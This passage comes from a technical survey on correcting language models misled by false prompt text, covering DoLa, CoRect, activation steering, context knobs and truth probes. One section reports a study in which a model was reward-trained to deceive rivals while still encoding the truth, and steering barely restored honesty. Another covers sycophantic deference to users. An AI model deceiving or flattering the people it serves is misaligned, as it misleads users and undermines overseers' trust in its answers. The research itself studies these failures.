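| No reliability scaling | 68.6 | 76.1 |
| No conflict gate | 70.5 | 77.5 |

Token-level correction matters most, but the filter alone raises accuracy with false contexts from 30.0% to 52.8%. Since the filter acts only if the full prompt does not favour the context answer, many of the original failures were probably narrow. Using the three closed-book wordings raises accuracy by 19 points with false contexts but lowers it by four with correct ones. Removing either the conflict gate or reliability scaling lowers accuracy by three to five points with both kinds of context.

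In strict mode, intent-guided decoding made Qwen2.5-14B repeat the swapped name in 81.0% of NQ-Swap questions, up from 63.0%. The method is answer-blind, but the user must indicate whether truth or the document matters more. It also requires knowing which part of the prompt is context, and it is much slower than ordinary decoding because it makes five predictions per token.

### Contrasting an early layer with the last

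A contrast can also use two layers from a single run, which avoids having to identify the context. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the readout to an early layer and to the last one, then favours tokens that became more likely between them. It therefore subtracts the earlier layer's prediction, which early exit uses as the answer.

Their example is the capital of the US state of Washington. "Seattle" has about the same probability throughout the layers, perhaps because it is a plausible continuation, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones. The score is

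score(t) = log p(t at the last layer) − log p(t at the early layer)

DoLa applies this only to tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability at the last layer, and excludes all others. For each new token, it picks the early layer whose prediction has the greatest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the last layer's. It searches a range of layers that the researchers chose for each task using validation questions.

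Whether DoLa would help with the Polish prompt depends on when each city gains probability. In the invented example used for early exit, "Warsaw" fell from 0.84 at layer 20 to 0.07 at the final layer, while "London" rose from 0.16 to 0.93. DoLa would favor "London" because it rose, and would exclude "Warsaw" because 0.07 is less than a tenth of 0.93. If "London" instead fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while "Warsaw" rose from 0.1 to 0.4, DoLa would correct the answer. Recall and copying both seem to happen in late layers, so we can't safely assume either pattern.

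The original tests of DoLa contained no misleading text. On TruthfulQA's open questions, DoLa raised the share of answers rated both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA base models, for example from 26.9% to 40.8% in the smallest. DoLa made generation only 1% to 8% slower. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy at picking the single best answer rose by 6.6 points in the smallest model, but changed by no more than 1.2 points in the others and fell in one of them. Chuang and colleagues found that contrasting layers did not improve factual accuracy in a small GPT-2 model.

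Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether such gains carry over to models trained as assistants. The study covers 15 methods, five models and three question sets, though not every combination of them. Sun used six controls:

- training learned methods on questions from a different dataset;
- rating answers with two judge models and several judging prompts;
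- comparing each method with simple changes to the sampling settings;
- checking answers of similar length, and answers that were not refusals, separately;
- calculating confidence intervals;
- repeating the evaluation with different random seeds.

The controls reversed some conclusions. For example, a small trained network that adjusts logits appeared to gain 7.5 points under the usual conditions but scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding under the stricter ones.

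Sun tried seven ways of choosing DoLa's layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored between 58.0% and 60.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with about 61% for greedy decoding. These differences are too small to show that DoLa did harm. Sun estimates that the tests could miss effects of less than about 4.8 points, but they should have detected a gain of 12 points.

The study suggests that training a model to be an assistant already achieves most of what adjusting its output probabilities could, and that the remaining errors may require reasoning. As evidence, asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before answering raised its score by 12 points. But the same instruction did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, though it helped considerably on the other two question sets.

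The evidence that instruction tuning is the cause is indirect. Sun took the 12-point gain from earlier work rather than remeasuring it on a base model, and had to rewrite DoLa because the original code does not support Llama 3. The model family, judges and code all differ from the original study. Neither study tested whether DoLa recovers a correct answer when the prompt has misled the model.

In MisleadQA, fewer misled answers did not mean more correct ones, and Sun's results for another contrastive method show a similar problem. Increasing the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0 raised the share of truthful answers from 84% to 93%, but the answers also became more cautious. The share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

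### When memory overrides a correct prompt

*CoRect* uses a contrast to choose a token and then edits hidden states to support it. It targets cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. In 282 errors, the correct answer was available from the document and ranked first at some layer, but then lost its lead. This happened in the later layers in 154 cases and only at the last layer in the other 128. These cases show that a model can lose information it has read, but they don't show that it can lose a memorised fact such as Warsaw.

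CoRect runs the model once on the full prompt and once on the general instructions alone. It applies the readout to the last few layers of both runs and finds the tokens whose probability the full prompt raises most. Among these, it ranks tokens higher if they appear in the context and receive attention from the last layer. The highest-ranked token becomes the target t, so the method does not require the correct answer.

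It then looks for MLPs whose output m points away from the target's unembedding direction û(t), and changes them:

new m = m − α (m · û(t)) û(t), if m · û(t) is negative

With α = 1, this edit stops the MLP from suppressing the target. With a larger α, the MLP promotes the target instead. The edit works better than outputting the target directly, because the selected token is sometimes slightly wrong. In one example, direct output produced "Ciff Richard", while the edited model wrote "Cliff Richard".

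On NQ-Swap, Mistral-7B gave the name in the document 44.5% of the time with greedy decoding, 65.7% with context-aware decoding and 70.4% with CoRect. On the original, correct documents, context-aware decoding lowered the model's accuracy from 46.3% to 33.5%, whereas CoRect raised it to 56.3%. With Llama-3-8B, however, context-aware decoding scored slightly higher than CoRect on NQ-Swap. CoRect also takes longer than ordinary decoding because it requires extra runs and edits.

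On the Polish prompt, CoRect would probably select "London" as its target, since the false sentence contains that word and makes it more likely. It would then weaken the MLPs that make "London" less likely, including any that do so while recalling "Warsaw". A version that protects memory would need to select its target from a prediction made without the false sentence, which again requires deciding which source to trust.

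### Adding a fixed bonus to chosen tokens

In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) change the logits without a second prediction, using a table prepared in advance. The table scores each token by comparing its frequency in texts with a desired trait, such as simple language, with its frequency in other texts. At each step, their method adds 1.5 to the logits of the higher-scoring half of the model's 100 most likely tokens. They call this logit steering. Unlike activation steering, it leaves the hidden states unchanged.

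The method works well for style. GPT-4o judged that Llama-3.1-8B wrote at the intended reading level 84.5% of the time with the method, compared with 37.1% when the prompt only asked for that level. Shuffling the scores in the table lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points across the three reading levels, so it matters which tokens get the bonus.

An and colleagues did not test factual answers, and a table of this kind is poorly suited to them. It gives "Warsaw" the same score for Poland, where it is the right answer, and for France, where it is wrong. If "Warsaw" and "London" are both in the favoured half, each gains 1.5 and the margin between them stays the same. Recovering a displaced fact requires a signal that depends on the question, which a prediction without the misleading text can provide.

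## How readout-based methods differ from activation steering

Like logit steering with its table of token bonuses, activation steering uses a change prepared in advance, but it applies that change inside the network, so the remaining layers can still compute the specific answer. A single vector that shifts a model towards its memorised answers could therefore lead it to "Warsaw" for Poland and "Tokyo" for Japan. In three small models, such a vector restored 25% to 74% of the memorised answers that a false sentence had displaced. The method does not require knowing the correct token, but it provides no way to distinguish false prompts from true ones.

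### Building a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described a simple version of activation steering, called *activation addition*, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer. They then added the resulting vector to the hidden states while the model processed a new prompt. In GPT-2 XL, a vector made from the word "weddings" raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

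A single pair of prompts can differ in many irrelevant ways, so researchers usually average over many examples. For two contrasting sets of examples, A and B, the vector at layer ℓ is

v = average of h_ℓ over A − average of h_ℓ over B

and steering adds it with strength α:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α v

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions. In set A, a prompt about Poland has the state (5, 3) and one about Japan has (5, −3). In set B, prompts about the same countries have the states (1, 3) and (1, −3). The averages are (5, 0) and (1, 0), so the difference between them, v, is (4, 0). The second dimension, which distinguishes Poland from Japan, cancels out in the averages, so v captures only the difference between the sets.

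An unembedding vector, by contrast, belongs to one particular word, such as "Warsaw".

### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a vector for the choice between using the prompt and using memory. For each fact, drawn from 27 kinds, they had a language model write two short sentences containing the same false answer. The relevant sentence makes a false claim about the subject, for example that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The irrelevant sentence includes the Americas in a remark about heirloom seeds. The vector is the average hidden state for irrelevant sentences minus the average for relevant ones.

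The researchers calculated the steering vector at every layer and at three positions: the subject, the false answer and the last token. Applying it with a positive strength should make the model treat the false answer as irrelevant and recall the true one, while a negative strength should make the model copy a word it would otherwise ignore.

The test questions came from PopQA and a similar set, EntityQuestions. Farahani and colleagues kept questions that each model could answer correctly from memory but answered falsely after an authoritative false sentence, so the questions are close to misled cases. Before steering, the models almost never gave the true answer after such a sentence. The table shows the percentage of exactly matching answers when the researchers steered at the false answer's position, with a strength of 30 for recall and −3 for copying.

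| Model | Recall, PopQA | Recall, EntityQuestions | Copying, PopQA | Copying, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 (layer 6) | 42 or 53 (layer 6) | 34 (layer 12) | 38 (layer 12) |
| T5Gemma-2B | 73 or 74 (layer 3) | 74 (layer 2) | 46 or 54 (layer 10) | 39 (layer 10) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25 (layer 5) | 36 (layer 2) | 15 (layer 5) | 17 (layer 5) |

The table gives two numbers where the paper's text and figure caption differ. Each result comes from the best-performing layer, so a layer chosen in advance using other questions might do somewhat worse.

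The table shows higher success rates for recall, but the paper's subtitle calls copying easier to induce because it took less effort. Copying needed a tenth of the strength, barely affected fluency, and worked at all three positions, while recall worked only at the false answer. Steering at the subject or the last token made the models copy less but did not bring back the true answer. Recall also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, although the researchers still consider a strength of 30 workable. At a strength of 100, the output collapsed while word-overlap scores often stayed high, so a good answer score alone is not evidence that the text is usable.

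To see how steering restores recall, Farahani and colleagues measured attention in Gemma2-2B on 1,434 PopQA questions. After they steered at the false answer, later heads paid less attention to it and more to the subject, and the true answer became more probable than the false one. On the Polish prompt, attention would move from "London" to "Poland". The MLPs also seemed to support the true answer slightly more after steering, but the evidence for this was weak.

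The vector is general, but the method still requires knowing where the suspected false answer appears in the prompt. The vector also distinguishes relevant sentences from irrelevant ones, not true ones from false ones, because both kinds contained the same false answer. Applying it to "Spain" in a correct report of the 2026 World Cup final would probably push the model back to "Argentina".

The models in these experiments were prompted to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge otherwise. The vector may therefore partly counteract that instruction, and Farahani and colleagues say the vector could change with the prompt. They also suggest, based on the weaker results in OLMo-2-1B, that the effect grows with model size, but three models with one or two billion parameters are too few to establish that.

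### A context knob

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a direction that controls the same choice from the last token of the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. After fine-tuning the model to follow either instruction, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction.

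Copying attention outputs from one prompt to the other in layers 12 to 16 switched the model's preference between the two answers. The answer from the passage became likely only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source well before it selects an output word. A method that edits the final state acts too late to change which source the model uses.

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that carries the choice. They did not average hidden states. They trained a vector u of length 1 so that exchanging two prompts' components along u would also exchange their answers. To steer the model, they left out the instruction and set the component to a fixed value c:

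h′ = h − (h · u) u + c u

The method sets each state's component to a target value c, which is −6 for memory and +6 for context. Unlike adding a vector, this changes each state only as much as needed to reach the target. For memory, a state whose component is +4 moves by 10 units, while one at −5 moves by 1.

*Pair accuracy* counts a question only if the model gives the memorised answer with the knob at one setting and the passage's answer at the other. Steering the fine-tuned model gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions. Steering along the same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which was not fine-tuned for this task and did much worse with written instructions. Every success requires the memorised answer, so that model recovered it on at least 73% of the questions.

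This result is strong because the false answers came in whole paragraphs, which usually mislead models more than single sentences do. The direction also worked in the base model when the prompt contained ten worked examples, but pair accuracy was 0% without them. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Farahani and colleagues concluded that intervening at the last token is too late to restore recall, yet the direction found by Minder and colleagues works there. The two studies used different models and prompts, but how they found their directions may matter more. Farahani and colleagues used the difference between relevant and irrelevant sentences, which may be useful mainly where the model evaluates the false answer. Minder and colleagues trained their direction specifically to change the model's final choice.

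Another approach replaces the single direction with many narrower ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of learned features, most of them inactive at any one time:

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Here the f's are feature directions, the a's are their strengths, and b is a constant. *SpARE* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) finds features associated with relying on context or on memory and changes their strengths. According to Farahani and colleagues, this can make the model favour either source when the two conflict. Sparse features may be easier to interpret than an average, but they are not necessarily better for steering. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than simple prompting.

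### Losing useful corrections

A steering vector that makes a model less easily misled can also make it less likely to use correct information in its prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this by adding a suggested answer to factual questions and attributing it either to the user or to a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For half the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

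The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy by giving all the models system prompts that warned against deferring to the user, and by applying activation steering to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These measures made the models adopt fewer of the user's suggestions, but also fewer suggestions from reliable sources. In the two open-weight models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.90.

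That figure combines steering with system prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of steering. A high correlation also does not measure the relative size of the two reductions. The correlation would be perfect even if trust in the user fell by 40 points for every 10-point fall in trust in reliable sources. The side effect is well supported, but this result does not show how large it is with steering alone.

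Shapira and colleagues found the same connection in unmodified models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When suggestions came from more credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looks more robust to misleading users, but it also rejects most of the good advice. When the researchers removed a small set of weights that support sycophancy from open models, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

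A sycophancy vector therefore also needs testing on prompts with correct information.

### The two families side by side

The table compares typical methods of each kind.

| | Readout-based methods | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | The unembedding vectors of particular tokens | Hidden states from contrasting examples |
| Target | The score of one token, or the margin between two | A general tendency, such as relying on memory |
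| What the user must know beforehand | Usually the correct token, the false token or both | Which source to favour, and sometimes where the false answer is |
| Preparation | Little for the direction itself | Contrasting examples, and a search for a layer and a strength |
| Layers that run afterwards | None after an edit to the final state, some after an edit in a middle layer | Often half of the network or more |
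| Typical failure | The first token is right and the rest of the answer is wrong, or another wrong token wins | The model also ignores correct context, or the text becomes less fluent |

The most important difference is what the user of a misled model must already know. Someone who already knows that the answer is "Warsaw" hardly needs the model's help, but a general vector can still be useful to someone who knows only that the prompt is unreliable, because the model supplies the specific answer.

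However, steering has less predictable effects. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate in advance whether raising a token's score would put it above its competitor. No comparable formula exists for an edit at layer 6, because its effect depends on how all the later layers process it. Finding a suitable layer and strength therefore takes trial and error, and the result may not carry over to another model. Da Silva and colleagues tested steering in 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using two kinds of vectors built from worked examples. The effects varied widely, and many models did not improve or got worse.

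### Where the border blurs

Two separate questions are mixed together in the division between readout-based methods and steering. One is whether the direction comes from the output map (the unembedding vectors) or from recorded activations. The other is whether the method acts in the middle of the network or at the output. The main methods combine the answers in different ways:

| Method | Where the signal comes from | Where it acts |
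|---|---|---|
| Raising the correct token's projection | Output map | After the last layer |
| Removing the false token's direction | Output map, with or without an average of what later layers do | Middle layers |
| Early exit | Output map applied to a middle-layer state | At the output, with no edit to the state |
| Logit steering | Word frequencies in other texts | At the output |
| Steering vector or context knob | Activations | Early or middle layers |

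Removing the false token's direction is the clearest example of a method that combines both approaches. It uses the readout to choose the direction, but like steering, it edits states that later layers then process. The source of the direction mattered in Minerva-7B, where removing a probe's direction from the same layers corrected no answers.

The source of a method's directions can be a matter of degree, since the Jacobian lens's directions depend on both the output map and the model's recorded behaviour on sample prompts.

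Even the difference between editing a hidden state and editing logits can disappear. If someone adds a vector δ to the final state after normalisation, then

new logit(t) = u(t) · (h + δ) = u(t) · h + u(t) · δ

Each token receives a bonus of u(t) · δ, so raising the projection on "Warsaw" is the same as adding a particular set of bonuses to the logits, with larger ones for words whose vectors point in a similar direction. But most sets of bonuses do not correspond to any single δ, because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions.

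Researchers classify these methods differently. Turner and colleagues distinguish interventions on activations from interventions during decoding, such as changes to token probabilities. An and colleagues use the word "steering" for a method that changes only logits. Da Silva and colleagues call DoLa a steering method, although it does not change the hidden states. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and sorts methods by what they edit, which puts DoLa with those that change token scores.

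The labels matter when researchers generalise from one method to another. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa improved the choice of the single best TruthfulQA answer in only two of ten models, LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B. This suggests that DoLa is not broadly useful, but it is not evidence against adding vectors to hidden states, even though the paper uses the same word for both.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

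In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misled model can be corrected by moving its hidden states along a direction that distinguishes true answers from false ones. They used seven GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 117 million to seven billion parameters, and trained linear probes to tell from the hidden states whether a model's answer to a TriviaQA question was wrong.

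The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best probes scored between 0.583 and 0.726, depending on the model. The researchers then tried steering by adding the average difference between the states for wrong and right answers, in both directions and at three strengths. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting.

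This result comes from a test under conditions unfavorable to steering. The probes were weak, and in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's ordinary confidence in its answer detected errors better than the probes did. Roy and colleagues also steered at only one layer and one position, just before the answer began, and they acknowledge that another intervention might succeed. A correction rate of zero could also mean either that the vector changed nothing or that it changed many answers into other wrong ones.

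The errors were also a poor match for the Polish prompt. Nothing had misled the models, and they answered between 10% and 64% of the questions correctly, so many of the wrong answers probably concerned facts they had never learned, which no general direction can supply.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) stated the truth in the prompt, so a false answer could not come from missing knowledge. The model plays a game in which it sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave the false answer on every test question from a rival.

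A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000, so the model's states still contained the true bit, although some of that information may have been copied from the prompt. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which seemed to show that the true bit was gone. However, this probe may have learned to predict the answer the model should give, which always matches the true bit with allies and is always its opposite with rivals. Such a probe would rank the true bits almost perfectly in reverse on conversations with rivals.

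Steering along this perfectly informative direction made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of Gemma that Jayabahu had only instructed to deceive rivals, the direction from the better probe also had less effect on the answers than the direction from the ally-only probe. When the true bit was 1, steering along the better probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while steering along the ally-only probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

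Steering did affect Qwen2.5-14B. Adding a vector more than twice as long as a typical hidden state raised the share of truthful answers to 57% when the true bit was 1. The longest vector Jayabahu added to the reward-trained Gemma was only 1.35 times as long as a typical state, so a longer one might have had some effect there too.

In this game, adding a direction that represents "the bit is 1" moves every answer towards 1, which is right when the true bit is 1 and wrong when it is 0. Adding the same vector on every trial therefore cannot show that the model has gone back to using the truth. Similarly, a direction that separates true statements from false ones does not contain the name "Warsaw", so it can help only if later layers use it to choose between answers the model can already produce.

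*Inference-Time Intervention*, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses probes to find attention heads that respond differently to true and false statements, then steers the outputs of those heads. According to Huang, it raised the share of LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text. Huang also cites an experiment in which moving hidden states along a truth direction changed whether a model labelled statements as true or false.

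These results show that truth directions can affect answers, but not that they can restore a displaced fact. TruthfulQA is closer to a misled case than TriviaQA, because a model may have learned both the misconception and the truth, but TruthfulQA's questions contain no false statement for the model to copy. Labelling a statement also requires only a choice between two responses, whereas answering a question about Poland requires a specific name.

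The copying vector and the context knob, neither of which comes from a truth detector, give better evidence for this problem. Farahani and colleagues derived the copying vector by contrasting cases where models copy with cases where they recall, and Minder and colleagues trained the context knob, also a direction, to change the answer. To recover a fact, it therefore seems better to choose a direction by its effect on answers than by how accurately it detects errors.

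### Renewed recall or a pushed output

When steering changes a model's answer from "London" to "Warsaw", it may have restored the process by which the model normally recalls the capital, or it may have pushed the later layers to the same output in some other way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) develops tests that can help separate these possibilities.

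The researchers started with a case in which they knew what a successful edit should do. They fine-tuned language models to read a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit whose value depended on the order of the moves. At one point in the sequence, they flipped this bit in the model's hidden state without changing the written text.

If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the model's answer to match, so the edit had replaced a value that the model went on to use, rather than just promoting a fixed answer.

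They then tested *function vectors*, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples of a task. The tasks included translating English words into Spanish and putting verbs into the past tense. To make misleading prompts, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for cat. They tried to restore the right answer to the final question by steering the model.

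For comparison, they also copied hidden states from a prompt with correct examples into the last position of the shuffled prompt. Doing this at the chosen layer and every later one produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model. The table shows how much of the resulting gain in margin three smaller interventions achieved.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
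|---|---|---|
| Copying the state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

Steering succeeded by moving the model far from the state it would normally have reached at that layer, rather than by recreating that state. Copying the normal state itself had almost no effect, and the full-strength steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' states in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

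The vector's direction still mattered, but more in Llama than in Qwen. Other vectors of the same length did little or made the answer worse in Llama, while three comparison vectors worked slightly better than the task's own vector in Qwen. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose settings where steering was effective. They also edited only the last position, so the model's normal process may still depend on information spread over several positions or layers.

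Farahani and colleagues' recall vector may be similarly unnatural, since they added 30 times the average difference between irrelevant and relevant sentences. The comparison with Shih and colleagues' figures is rough, because averaging makes a vector shorter than most of the individual differences that were averaged.

An answer can still come from the model's memory when steering puts the model in an unnatural state. The recall vector is an average over thousands of examples, so it cannot contain the right answer to each test question. If it leads a model to "Warsaw" for Poland and "Tokyo" for Japan, the model must have supplied those names. The shift in attention from the false answer to the subject is also consistent with the model recalling the fact again. The best explanation of the copying experiments is probably that unusually strong steering blocks the false answer and lets ordinary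 recall determine the output.

Raising the correct token's score after the last layer cannot restore the model's recall, because the user supplies "Warsaw" and no layers remain to retrieve it. Ruscio and Thompson's rate of correct first tokens therefore measures how well the method controls the output, not whether the model can access the fact in memory.

Removing the false token's direction in the middle layers falls between these cases. This method corrected some of Minerva-7B's answers without being given the correct tokens, so the model must have produced them. If a correct token already ranked second, though, the model didn't need to recall anything new. Early exit doesn't modify the activations.

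Follow-up questions could help distinguish a model that recalls the fact from one whose output has been pushed toward the right word. After the false sentence about London, someone could ask which river flows through Poland's capital. A model that has returned to using Warsaw should answer "the Vistula", and its answers to other questions about the city should also fit Warsaw. Making the word "Warsaw" more likely at the output would not produce these answers.

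Minder and colleagues came closest to testing whether a restored fact supports further reasoning, using questions that need an extra step. One prompt contains two statements, that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, followed by the question of which country Tunis is in. With the knob set to context, the model has to combine the two statements to reach "France". Steering did about as well as written instructions on such questions, or better, so the knob can change the information that the model reasons from. With the knob set to memory, however, the model can recall "Tunisia" directly, so these experiments don't test reasoning from a restored fact.

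## Deciding when to overrule the prompt

People who ask a language model for a fact cannot supply the correct token, and they usually don't know whether the text in the prompt is false. The text may also be more accurate than the model's memory, for example if it is a news report of Spain's World Cup win. A method for recovering correct answers therefore needs a signal that the text is misleading and a rule for acting on that signal. Most available signals are much better at detecting a conflict between the text and the model's memory than at detecting which is right.

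### A hundred prompts

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts that each contain added text. In 80 of them, the text is accurate and the model answers correctly. In the other 20, false text leads the model to a wrong answer on a question it could have answered correctly without the text. A method that favours the model's memory over the prompt corrects 15 of these 20, a recovery rate of 75%. It also turns 20 of the 80 correct answers into wrong ones, because the model's memory was outdated or missing in those cases.

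| | Correct with misleading text (of 20) | Correct with accurate text (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Method applied to every prompt | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Method applied only to flagged prompts | 12 | 78 | 90 |

The total changes by

misleading prompts × recovery rate − accurate prompts × loss rate = 20 × 0.75 − 80 × 0.25 = −5

With these two rates, the method raises accuracy only if more than a quarter of all prompts are misleading.

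The last row adds a signal that flags 80% of the misleading prompts and 10% of the accurate ones. This calculation assumes that the method works equally well on flagged and unflagged prompts, which is optimistic. A signal based on conflict with the model's memory will flag accurate texts that contradict the model, and those are the texts on which a method that favours memory turns correct answers into wrong ones. If this happened on all eight wrongly flagged prompts, the total would be 84 instead of 90.

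### The cost of favouring memory

Methods that make a model more factual can make it worse at using its prompt, even if they were not designed to resist misleading text. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, measured both effects in two Llama-2 chat models. They tested DoLa, Inference-Time Intervention and three other methods: CD, which contrasts a large model with a small one; ICD, which contrasts a model with a version altered to hallucinate; and TruthX, which edits the outputs of attention heads and MLPs.

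Use of the prompt was measured with multi-step questions from the MQuAKE dataset, with invented changes to the facts supplied in the prompt. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German, then asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. A model that follows the prompt should answer "German". The table shows the percentage of these questions that the model answered as the prompt requires, after ten worked examples with written reasoning. Beside it is the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which the model picked the single best answer.

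| Method | 7B: TruthfulQA | 7B: follows the prompt | 13B: TruthfulQA | 13B: follows the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 82.5 | 37.7 | 86.3 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 62.5 | 37.3 | 70.3 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 60.5 | 45.6 | 67.6 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 37.0 | 65.7 | 38.9 | 65.7 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 26.5 | not tested | not tested |
| CD | not tested | not tested | 28.2 | 64.9 |

TruthX improved truthfulness the most but also reduced use of the prompt the most, from 82.5% to 26.5%. The results give this as a relative fall of 67.9%, but the abstract gives 69.7%. DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention reduced use of the prompt by 16 to 21 points and either barely improved the choice of the best answer or made it worse. The losses in prompt use persisted with a procedure that splits each question into single steps and checks each step against the supplied changes.

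To explain the losses, Bi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the tokens that distinguish the new answer from the remembered one. Every method made the new answer's tokens less probable and the remembered answer's more probable, and under TruthX the remembered answer dominated. In a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states, adding the new facts moved the states less under Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX than in the unmodified model. The probabilities are better evidence because such a projection can distort distances, but they mostly reflect the same result just before the model generates its answer.

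The supplied "facts" were false, and one response counted as a failure objected that the official language of the US is not German. Someone trying to recover correct answers from a misled model would want that objection. But a genuine update can also contradict the model's memory, and the worked examples had shown the models that they should accept the changes. Some failures were formatting errors, so the fall in accuracy does not measure only distrust of the prompt.

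Switching off attention heads carries a similar risk, because the same heads can carry correct information from the prompt.

### Disagreement with memory

The simplest signal is whether the model's answer changes when the text is removed. Checking this takes one extra run and requires knowing which part of the prompt to remove. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

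Always answering from memory is better than using the documents only when false documents are common. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters trivia questions with either no document, a correct one, or one in which another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% correctly without a document, 88.8% with a correct one and 35.8% with a false one. Ignoring every document would therefore give it more correct answers only if more than about 34% of the documents were false. This threshold ranges from 31% to 74% across the six models and is highest for the model that answered the fewest questions correctly without a document.

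If 20% of the documents were false, Llama-3-8B would score about 78% by always using them and 71% by never using them. A perfect signal, which discarded only the false documents, would raise the score to about 85%. A real signal has to achieve part of that seven-point gain without losing too many correct answers that depend on a correct document.

### Confidence

A rule can break the tie by comparing how reliable the two sources are. Let c be the probability that the model's memory is right and t the probability that the text is right, and assume that the two are independent. When the answers differ, the relevant probabilities are proportional to

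memory right and text wrong: c(1 − t)

text right and memory wrong: (1 − c)t

Memory is the better choice exactly when c is greater than t. In the example of 100 prompts, t is 0.8, so the model should use the text if its confidence in its memory is 70%, and its memory if that confidence is 90%. Assuming the memory and the text never give the same wrong answer, a memory held with 90% confidence would be right in about 64% of the cases where the two disagree. The text would be right in 29%, and neither would be right in 7%.

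At odds like these, it may be better to report both answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* does this. It attaches a learned confidence to each remembered fact and treats trust in the text as an explicit prior, as t does here. The user or developer then has to state how reliable the source is, an assumption that most other methods leave hidden in a threshold.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) compares two ways of deciding. In the first, the model considers its confidence in both answers and reasons to a final answer. In the second, the model estimates the two confidences and a fixed rule selects the answer. As the comparison with intent-guided decoding showed, such a rule can do well with false contexts but poorly with correct ones.

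The weak point is the confidence estimate. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed small models into giving up correct answers. The models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 123 of the 124 resulting false answers. Liu and colleagues found systematic overconfidence in all six of their models. Even a well-calibrated estimate can fail on facts that have changed since the model's training, such as who the football world champions are.

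A method can also track confidence from layer to layer, as risk-controlled early exit does. The intermediate layers contain useful information. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, and those that used the lens readings from all layers except the last beat those that used the last layer alone.

### Signals inside the model

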